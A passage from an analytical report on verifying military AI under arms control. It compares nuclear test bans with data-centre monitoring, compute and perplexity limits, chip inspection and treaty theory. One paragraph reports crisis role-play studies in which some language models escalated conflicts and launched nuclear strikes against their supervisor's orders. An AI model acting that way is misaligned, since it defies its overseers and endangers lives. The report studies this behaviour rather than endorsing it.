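A full-size aircraft needs more caution than a drone weighing less than a kilogram. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes tests of the X-62A, a modified F-16. In less than a year, the team went from installing AI agents in the aircraft to flying the first dogfight against a human pilot, making 21 test flights and changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. Twenty-one flights are few for a new kind of fighter control system, but they had to take place in the open air, and the number of software changes suggests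 that much work remained after simulation.

Target recognition is harder to simulate because nobody can write equations for what an enemy vehicle will look like. Racing gates are easy targets by comparison, because the Delft team knew their size, shape and position in advance and nobody was trying to hide them. The team still used one real photograph for every seven artificial images to train its gate recogniser. *SkyDreamer* (2025) criticises the champion-level racing systems for depending on mapped tracks and gates of known size.

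An army vehicle may be covered in mud or netting, and its crew has good reason to disguise it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn that AI models are often "brittle", meaning that their performance can drop sharply in conditions that differ from their training data. A model trained on pictures of forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. This can happen even when the training data were varied. If developers test a weapon only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it to do well there, its performance in the tropics may get worse without anyone noticing. These examples are hypothetical and have no measured error rates, but brittleness is a familiar problem in civilian AI.

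More real images would help, and surveillance drones and recordings of earlier fighting can supply them without weapon trials. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 counts operational data from two decades of American operations among the country's main advantages (Department of War, 2026). A country without such an archive has to collect its own images, buy them or accept more doubt about its targeting.

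A human enemy's behaviour is the hardest thing to simulate. Most drone-racing systems avoid the problem by ignoring their opponents. Swift received no information about the other drone and flew the same way whether it was ahead or behind. The Delft drone, which could not detect other aircraft, flew into a rival in a four-drone race. In a similar race in January 2026, only one of the four drones finished, although none of them was trying to stop the others.

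A combat program can practise against opponents that fight back. Developers can let it fight copies of itself, which improve as it does, or build rival programs with different tactics. The AlphaDogfight agents faced five such rival programs in their first round (Host, 2020, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*). But a simulated opponent can only do what the simulator allows. If the simulator has no decoys or jamming, practising in it won't prepare the program for them.

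Outdoor trials only partly solve this. The opponents on a test range are colleagues who follow safety rules, and they may know little about what the enemy is planning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to gaps between performance in exercises and in combat, and worry that governments will look for conflicts in which to test their systems. Only a war can show how a drone copes with an enemy who is studying it, though more test flights can largely settle whether it handles well.

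### Software that never leaves the building

Targeting software and command-post aids don't fly, so their developers can skip the last step in the table. They can test targeting software by running recorded drone video through it and comparing the results with what human analysts found in it. To test a command-post aid, they can replay an old exercise or invent a crisis and ask experienced officers to judge the advice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two such systems as already deployed: the American Project Maven, which helps analysts find targets in images and other data, and the Israeli army's Lavender.

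Developers also need to know how people use the software. An officer who has seen a hundred good recommendations may approve the next one without checking it. An army can study this in a command-post exercise, where staff work through an invented battle at their usual desks. Hundreds of people can take part without any vehicles moving.

Published research on language models in crises gives an idea of what simulated tests can find. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* summarises two experiments in which researchers had models play national leaders. In the earlier one, all five models, including GPT-4, tended to escalate the conflict, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The later one tested twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

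All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a text role-play is very different from a real command post, so the results are weak evidence of how current military systems would behave. They do show that a developer can find an alarming fault in a decision aid using only computers. A government that ran the same experiment on its own system could easily keep both the test and the result secret.

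### Commercial models in uniform

Many military tools now start from a general-purpose model that a company has trained mainly for civilian customers. Armed forces can adapt such a model by training it further on military documents, connecting it to classified databases and planning software, or giving it written instructions for the task. Only further training changes the model's parameters.

Two early examples are Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from researchers linked to the Chinese army. Both teams built on Llama, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download. Defence contractors have also partnered with AI companies. Help Net Security lists Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

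In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its three million personnel, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) mentions plans to use Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on both classified and unclassified networks.

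The January strategy orders officials to get the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release, which leaves the military at most a month to test the released version. The strategy also groups testing and certification with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. Under this policy, a new military capability may begin with a public product launch, followed by a few weeks of work on government computers.

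### Simulation in the Pentagon's strategy

One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and link it more closely with development and operations. The name apparently comes from the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy commands real battles that he believes are simulated. If the project works, data from the field would improve the simulator, which developers could then use to prepare the next update. The strategy gives no technical details, but the Zurich researchers did broadly the same thing with their 50 seconds of flight data.

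Another project, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The strategy required each project to give its first demonstration within six months. A demonstration of this kind of software could take place in an ordinary office.

The Department of the Air Force (2026) followed with its own AI strategy, cleared for publication in April. Its section on modelling and simulation is mainly about training people. The strategy's plan to give developers synthetic data, pre-trained models and customised AI agents is more relevant, because all three reduce the need to collect data outdoors.

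The Pentagon does not intend to rely on simulation alone. In its strategy, it plans to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", which means giving AI to its users, collecting their comments within days and sending out updates. Outsiders might see some of this work. Swarm Forge, a project in which elite units try out new ways of fighting with AI, will probably use drones on a range. But a field experiment with GenAI.mil can be an officer typing a question at a desk, which outsiders are unlikely to see.

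## What outsiders can observe of AI development

Satellites can easily photograph the data centers where the commercial models behind GenAI.mil were trained. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. AI development therefore leaves traces, but they are useful for a test ban only if outsiders can tell from them what the developers are doing.

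### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's AI company built in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much outsiders can learn without the owner's help. It started up in a disused appliance factory in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips and had twice as many by early 2025. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station. The company had applied for permits for 15, and the city's mayor said that only 15 were running. In April the group used a thermal camera and found that 33 were hot, a sign that they were running.

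A private group with a hired aircraft corrected an official account of how much power the site was using. But the group could not tell from the turbines what the chips were computing, which included versions of Grok, the chatbot that the Pentagon later planned to use.

Outsiders can often see a data center taking shape months before the first chips arrive, as builders clear the land and then put up a substation and high-voltage lines. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so outsiders can also estimate the site's power from the fans and chillers on the roof. Chip sales are fairly visible too, because a few companies design the most advanced AI chips and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of them. In the United States, much of the best information comes from permit applications, utility filings and company accounts. Outsiders depend more on satellites and spies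 when a government publishes none of these.

| Trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and buildings | Location, size, rough completion date | Whether the halls are full |
| Substations and generators | The most power the site can draw | Which chips use it |
| Heat and cooling equipment | Whether the site is running, and roughly how hard | Whether the chips are training a model or serving users |
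| Chip sales and shipments | How much computing a buyer could have | Where the chips end up and what they do |
| Sudden swings in power demand | Perhaps that a large training run is under way | What the model is learning |

Swings in a data centre's power demand are the closest thing AI development has to the seismic signal of a nuclear test. Meta reported in 2024 that when the chips training its Llama 3 model paused or resumed together, the data centre's demand could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly. But these swings appear on the local grid, where a foreign government normally has no instruments, and operators have good engineering reasons to smooth them out with batteries. Even a perfect recording would show only that many chips were working in sync.

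Most of these traces are evidence of capacity. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly find in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that a state acting alone can learn in broad terms what a rival has invested in computing and power, but has no reliable way to learn in detail what the rival computes.

### A billionth of the computing

Smaller training runs also leave smaller physical traces. The usual measure of a run's size is compute, the number of operations it needs, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Swift, the Zurich racing drone, trained for 50 minutes on one workstation. A high-end gaming graphics card of that period could perform at most about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the whole run used no more than about 10¹⁷ operations. That is about a billionth of the Californian threshold, the same ratio as 150 grams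 of TNT to a 150-kiloton explosion.

The workstation that trained Swift probably used less than a kilowatt-hour of electricity, about as much as a kettle uses in half an hour. A combat drone would need more electricity to train than Swift did, especially for recognising targets, but its developers could probably still train it in a server room that looks like thousands of others.

Training a large commercial model leaves much bigger traces, which outsiders can see. But adapting the finished model for military use takes only a small fraction of that computing, or none if written instructions are enough, so outsiders can see less of the work as it becomes more specifically military.

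### Missiles, microbes and software

AI is one of many technologies with both civilian and military uses, and some of the others have proved easier to control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain these differences with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily one can tell military uses from civilian ones. They judge it by a technology's physical properties, how far military and civilian development differ, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

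Low distinguishability increases the monitoring states need. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous to accept, because an inspector who comes to check one thing may learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of the two a "dead zone", where they expect negotiations to fail. They checked the theory against 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons.

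The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to distinguish over time, as happened with long-range missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear missiles. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres, so American intelligence could tell them apart. In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits they could check by satellite. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets and their deployment, and less to better cameras.

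In biotechnology, by contrast, some lethal agents also have peaceful uses, and they are microscopic. As molecular biology spread through medicine and industry after 1953, inspections also became riskier for states to accept. States agreed to ban biological weapons, but Vaynman and Volpe consider the convention flawed because it has serious verification problems.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Outcome |
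|---|---|---|---|
| Silo-based missiles, from 1970 | High | Low | Limits that satellites could verify |
| Biotechnology, from 1953 | Low | High | A ban with serious verification problems |
| Data centres | Low | High | No limits |
| Drone software | Very low | High | No limits |

The last two rows are an extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe coded only weapons and weapon platforms, not components or means of production. But they placed drones themselves in the dead zone from 2006 on, and they expect military AI to end up there too, because any sign of its purpose would be hidden in the code.

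Outsiders can easily tell a data centre from a warehouse, but that does not show whether its use is military. A government could make this clearer by putting military computing in separate buildings on military bases, much as the Soviet Union put its missiles in silos. Outsiders could then identify some of the military's computing, but there could still be more in commercial buildings. Drone software is even harder to identify, because it has no building of its own and an engineer can convert a civilian program to military use without leaving any physical sign.

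Nuclear technology is an encouraging exception. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. But enrichment is not closely integrated with other military activities, so inspectors at a plant learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft. States have therefore accepted quite intrusive inspections. The case for verifying AI depends heavily on whether governments could come to treat a data centre like an enrichment plant.

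### Baker's case for inspecting chips

Baker argues that outsiders could check AI development, within limits. The argument covers only training that uses industrial quantities of specialised chips, and only checks that rely on mechanisms built into those chips. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the mechanisms were present and had not been tampered with. For each difficulty such a system would face, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that handled one at least as serious.

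States would have to give up some secrecy by disclosing where their data centres are, as nearly all have done for their nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear non-proliferation inspections. Nuclear verification also faced a lack of precedent, and its strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, non-proliferation inspections began with research reactors and later extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

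These comparisons hold only if governments prepare. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. States would also need to set up an initial system, even an incomplete one, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once there was the political will. Cheaper consumer chips must not offer a way around the rules. Baker also concedes that governments will tolerate a smaller burden from an AI treaty than from a nuclear one as long as they consider AI security a lower priority.

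Baker makes a reasonable case that no single obstacle is unprecedented. The case that an AI treaty would work is weaker, because Baker can match each difficulty with a different nuclear agreement, while an AI treaty would have to deal with all of them at once. Early nuclear non-proliferation inspections also concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite being under inspection. Inspecting declared data centres could give the same false reassurance.

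One of Baker's sample rules would require developers to train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. But a rule for large models would not cover a controller with 21,000 adjustable values, and inspectors watching data centres would have no reason to come across it.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack and colleagues start from harsher assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread a large training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will keep reducing the compute needed, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military work. All of this weakens what satellites can contribute. The solution they propose therefore needs the cooperation of the state under inspection, and would work roughly like this:

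1. While a data centre runs, trusted hardware produces a short code for each piece of data, software or model involved. The code, known as a cryptographic commitment, does not reveal the contents, but the owner cannot later substitute different contents without the code failing to match.
2. The owner later brings the real material to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
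3. Software there confirms that the material matches the earlier codes and tests whether the computation followed the rules.
4. The other side receives the verdict without seeing the material.

The trusted hardware could be part of the AI chip, since some leading chips already support confidential computing, or it could be a separate device that monitors the data centre's network traffic. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build some separate devices within months, though the network version still needs research. They are more doubtful than Baker about adding new mechanisms to the chips. Such chips would take years to spread, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

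Overall, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verifiability as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same five years, partly because armed forces would resist detailed inspection.

Unlike seismic monitoring, this scheme depends on the inspected state's permission at every step. If a state declined to take part, the others would have only pictures of its roofs and substations. Monitoring compute also has general weaknesses, such as the growing power of consumer chips and the falling cost of training, which are likely to get worse.

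### Looking for a yield

Yield is a convenient quantity for a nuclear treaty because it is a single number that outsiders can estimate and that indicates roughly what a tester could have learned. The closest equivalent in AI is the compute used for a training run:

C = N × p × u × t

where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and t is how long the run lasts.

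An outsider might estimate that a site like Colossus draws 280 megawatts. If it used chips of the 2024 generation, which each need about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, it would hold 200,000 of them. Newer chips might each use 2 kilowatts and work two and a half times as fast, so the site would hold only 140,000 but have 75 per cent more computing power. An error of that size is no worse than those in the old estimates of Soviet yields.

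The hardest terms to estimate are the chips' utilisation, u, and the training time, t. At 35 per cent of peak speed, 200,000 of the older chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days. In a year they could complete about 22 such runs or one run 22 times as large, or they could do no training and only answer users' questions. Satellite images would show the same warm building in each case. Unlike an explosion, a data centre runs continuously, so outsiders can estimate a ceiling on its compute but can hardly ever assign an amount to a particular run.

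Outsiders have guessed poorly at training compute, even for a company that operates in the open. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves in a rare move") reports McCandlish as saying that people often overestimate the figure. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, so a treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations might have missed many of the year's most capable systems.

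Yield estimates also have the advantage that rock changes very slowly, so once seismologists know the constants for Semipalatinsk, they can use them for decades. The relation between compute and capability, by contrast, keeps shifting because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains in describing its index of model capabilities. Negotiators who fixed a compute limit would have to keep lowering it to hold capability constant, and they could not measure from outside how far to lower it.

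### OpenAI and Anthropic on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the model instead of the machinery. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each word or part of a word, the model gives a probability to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

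perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and suggested that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up.

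Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's capability scores for four older OpenAI models, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

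| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

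Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a speed limit for AI; Anthropic replies that one measure is not enough"), Kaplan thinks a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model. By contrast, a state that wants to muffle a nuclear explosion has to dig an enormous cavity first. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to behave in ways their developers did not intend.

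The measure has some use despite these objections. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity became more capable over time, about half as fast as the best such models overall. If this also held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could slow progress by up to half. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea as a first step, but think it would need either good faith or skilled auditors who could read a company's training methods and data.

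Auditors would be essential, because perplexity is even harder to estimate from outside than compute. Nobody can work it out from a building's heat or power supply. The heights of the two companies' published curves cannot be compared either, because each company tests on its own data in its own units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and its contribution to AI research, and would place independent auditors inside the companies to check these measurements. Like CORRTEX, the cable that measured a bomb's yield from a hole beside it, this approach can work well, but only with the owner's consent.

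These measures would help little with a small autonomous weapon. A drone's flight controller does not predict text, so it has no perplexity in this sense, and it uses too little compute for outsiders to notice. A drone's equivalent of yield would be how well it flies and finds its targets, and outsiders have a chance to observe that only when somebody flies it outdoors.

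## Which arms controls the missing signature rules out

A test ban that states verify from a distance can restrain a weapon only if its developers need to test it, outsiders can detect the test, and outsiders can tell that it breaks the rules. Developers can do most of their work on military AI on computers, so they need few outdoor tests and outsiders can detect little of what they do. When a drone does fly outdoors, a distant camera usually cannot show whether software or a pilot is choosing its targets. A ban modeled on the nuclear test bans would therefore miss most of the work. Each step of this argument against a test ban is open to objection, and the objections help show which other controls might still work.

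### Objections to the argument

States can keep an agreement without being certain of catching every violation, as long as a violator would expect to lose by cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build this idea into a model of two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement without inspections can hold if

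[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the violator would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the most a violator can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

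Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the agreement holds as long as the watching state has a 22 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the watching state needs a chance of more than 60 per cent. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be enough, but the required chance of detection rises steeply for weapons that a state can acquire quickly, and few weapons change as quickly as software. The model also assumes that everyone finds out as soon as a secret effort succeeds. This is reasonable for a battleship but not for targeting software, which an army could use for years without its rivals knowing.

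Another objection, that no army would rely on a weapon that had never worked outdoors, has some merit for large vehicles such as the X-62A fighter, whose developers depend on outdoor trials. But small drones can fly in a hall, and targeting software and command-post aids never need outdoor tests. An army may also accept the uncertainty, as the Pentagon did in its January strategy.

Outsiders can also learn about a secret programme from spies, leaked documents and defectors, but no number of such sources can show that a programme doesn't exist. In the 1990s, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, and in Coe and Vaynman's account the truth came out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. After that, American analysts no longer found a lack of evidence reassuring. In 2002 they concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still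 pursuing banned weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Finally, negotiators could get around the identification problem by banning more. Just as the 1996 treaty covers every nuclear explosion, a new one could cover all outdoor weapon trials of uncrewed aircraft, no matter who or what controls them. Seeing such an aircraft bomb a target on a test range would then be enough to identify a violation. But many armies depend on remotely piloted drones and would have to stop testing those as well. The missing signature rules out controls on software, but controls on vehicles and what they do have a better chance of working.

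### Seven controls

| Control | What outsiders would have to establish | Can they do so from a distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on developing autonomous targeting | That nobody is writing or training the software | No |
| Capability ceiling | How well a system performs | No |
| Testing moratorium | That no trials take place, on computers or outdoors | Not for software, partly for large vehicles |
| Early warning of a new capability | That a rival is close to acquiring it | Rarely |
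| Limits on size, payload and similar features | What a vehicle looks like and carries | Yes for large vehicles, hardly for small ones |
| Rules on observable behaviour | What a vehicle did | Yes, if somebody is there to see it |
| Declaration of large training runs | That no large run goes undeclared | Only with help from the states involved |

A ban on developing autonomous targeting has the poorest prospects, because outsiders cannot detect either the training of the software or its connection to a weapon. A capability ceiling also fails, because outsiders cannot measure a targeting system's performance without its owner's help. Seismologists could estimate the yield of a Soviet nuclear test without Soviet help, even if they argued about the error. A targeting system has to be run on agreed test material, and its owner could supply a deliberately weakened copy.

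A testing moratorium would stop the live-fire trials that outsiders might see but still allow simulated ones, much as the Limited Test Ban still allowed underground nuclear tests. Simulated trials would be harder to detect than underground tests, which shook the ground. A moratorium could also lead armies to send less reliable weapons to war, if they kept developing autonomous weapons but stopped trying them outdoors.

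Early warning may be the most serious loss. Radioactive debris revealed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but a new targeting model leaves no comparable trace. When a company releases a powerful commercial model, foreign governments can see roughly what it can do, but not how a rival army has adapted it. Those adaptations may not become public until the army uses the model in a war.

Lamberth and Scharre look for controls that avoid these problems and identify four options. States could inspect military systems intrusively, limit the physical features of vehicles and munitions, regulate observable behaviour, or restrict computing hardware.

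Physical limits do not depend on what the software does. If governments are worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people, Lamberth and Scharre suggest, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Several Cold War treaties took this approach by limiting whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. Between the world wars, the great powers signed the Washington and London naval treaties, which limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without any inspections. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship from one source or another before long. A slightly overweight ship might escape notice, but it wouldn't matter much. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, as Coe and Vaynman explain, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers and nobody could tell the two industries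 apart.

A large uncrewed jet is like the battleship in this respect, while a small armed drone is more like the aircraft of the 1930s. A hobby drone can carry a grenade, so a ban on small armed drones would be hard to check. It would also take away a weapon that armies now use in very large numbers. A limit on large craft would be much easier to check, but it would leave their software, and everything smaller, unrestricted. That is a considerable gap if the worry is about autonomy, though Lamberth and Scharre attach no explicit reservation to this option.

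Rules on behaviour work best where vehicles from different countries meet. States could agree on how autonomous ships should act near other vessels and how armed ones should signal that they are about to escalate. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement inspired by the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. A captain can judge how another ship behaved without knowing whether a person or a program was steering it. But Lamberth and Scharre warn that the owner can change a system's behaviour quickly with a software update, and that the approach is useless where nobody can observe the behaviour.

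Targeting software is an example of the second problem. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was the Maven targeting system's use of old data that still listed the school as a military compound. Nobody could have worked out the software's role from the visible destruction.

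Accidents can also destroy a rule on behaviour. At the start of the Second World War, both Germany and Britain held back from bombing populated areas. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A software fault could have the same effect, because the other side would see the attack without seeing the fault that caused it.

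Even leaky hardware controls could hold a violator back, because training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips. Lamberth and Scharre nonetheless worry that models will need less computing to train over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition task halved every nine months. At that rate, a model that only just exceeds a limit today would need a sixteenth of the computing three years later. Trained models also spread, and open-source equivalents of GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original. Requiring states to declare their large training runs would have the same weaknesses and would miss small systems altogether. It would also depend on the cooperation of the states it covers, because outsiders cannot identify a particular run.

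### Inspecting instead

Outsiders who can't see the software from a distance could ask to inspect it on site. Lamberth and Scharre worry that inspectors might learn a weapon's weaknesses, and that an army could easily update the software after a visit. Devices could monitor the software for updates, but if an army made a legal improvement just before a conflict, the alert might convince its rival that the army was breaking the agreement.

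Coe and Vaynman's theory centres on the worry about weaknesses. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would do better to use what it learns in a war or an arms race. If showing compliance takes more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. In their model, what prevents agreement is the other things that inspectors see. If inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always be enough for a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

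Iraq is again the clearest case. The office that hid its weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq therefore obstructed inspections even after it had no banned weapons left to hide, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low and did not want anyone to find out, least of all France, which was counting on British protection.

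Coe and Vaynman may overstate their theory when they argue that domestic opposition to arms control results mainly from this conflict, since the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons whatever inspectors might see. But the theory fits military AI well. They expect the conflict to be severe when a capability is small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian technology and surrounded by other secrets, and targeting software is all of these. An inspector given a copy of the model to verify compliance could also use it to search for a paint scheme or decoy that defeats the weapon.

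In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and found a way to verify it. Satellites were not enough because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. In the second round, it asked for access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

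Inspectors also had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two as identical on the outside. However, the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons that pass through a missile's casing, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from outside. The measurement disclosed little beyond what inspectors needed to know for the treaty, and the missile's owner couldn't change the result with a few keystrokes.

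Whether an armed drone can choose its own targets may depend on a file in its memory, which emits no radiation. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, point out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what a neural network does from its internal values, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts data centres with enrichment plants, where inspectors can measure how far the uranium has been enriched. Inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones.

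States could try to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Hickey draws on the INF Treaty to argue that designers should do this. For example, a remotely piloted drone might have no onboard processor capable of recognising targets, and inspectors could open it up to check. This check would be more convincing if such processors were large or rare, but the kind of chip found in phones can run a useful recognition model, and a technician could fit one after the inspection.

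Daley is also pessimistic about better monitoring technology, at least on its own. The argument imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and to let it be monitored. This would be weaker than a cap on capability, because both could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

The same analysis that catches a hidden run can also extract other secrets from the reports. A series of routine confirmations might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what a future AI system could infer from data that its rival has stored. It therefore discloses less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents in the other country use this doubt to demand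 more access, and the fear of spying grows again. Daley argues that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder in this way.

This mechanism is plausible but not established, since no such agreement exists. The INF Treaty also shows that better instruments can have the opposite effect. The effect seems to depend on whether an improvement narrows what inspectors learn, as the neutron detector did, or adds to it. Daley similarly proposes that monitoring systems separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state be able to check what they collected and kept. The article concedes that whether engineers can achieve this against a hostile government is conjecture.

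The imagined agreement has two further limits. A state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn anyone. And if monitors discover a prohibited training run only after the model has been finished and copied, the warning comes too late. Declarations of large training runs are still worth pursuing for general-purpose models, because each side would learn something useful without having to agree on what counts as military.

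### Rules that nobody can check

Governments could also adopt a rule without any means of checking it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think this would be worse than having no rule. They observe that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this phrase.) They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese government quietly ignores it. They would rather the United States and its allies denied China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and they cite estimates that the advantage could last five to ten years.

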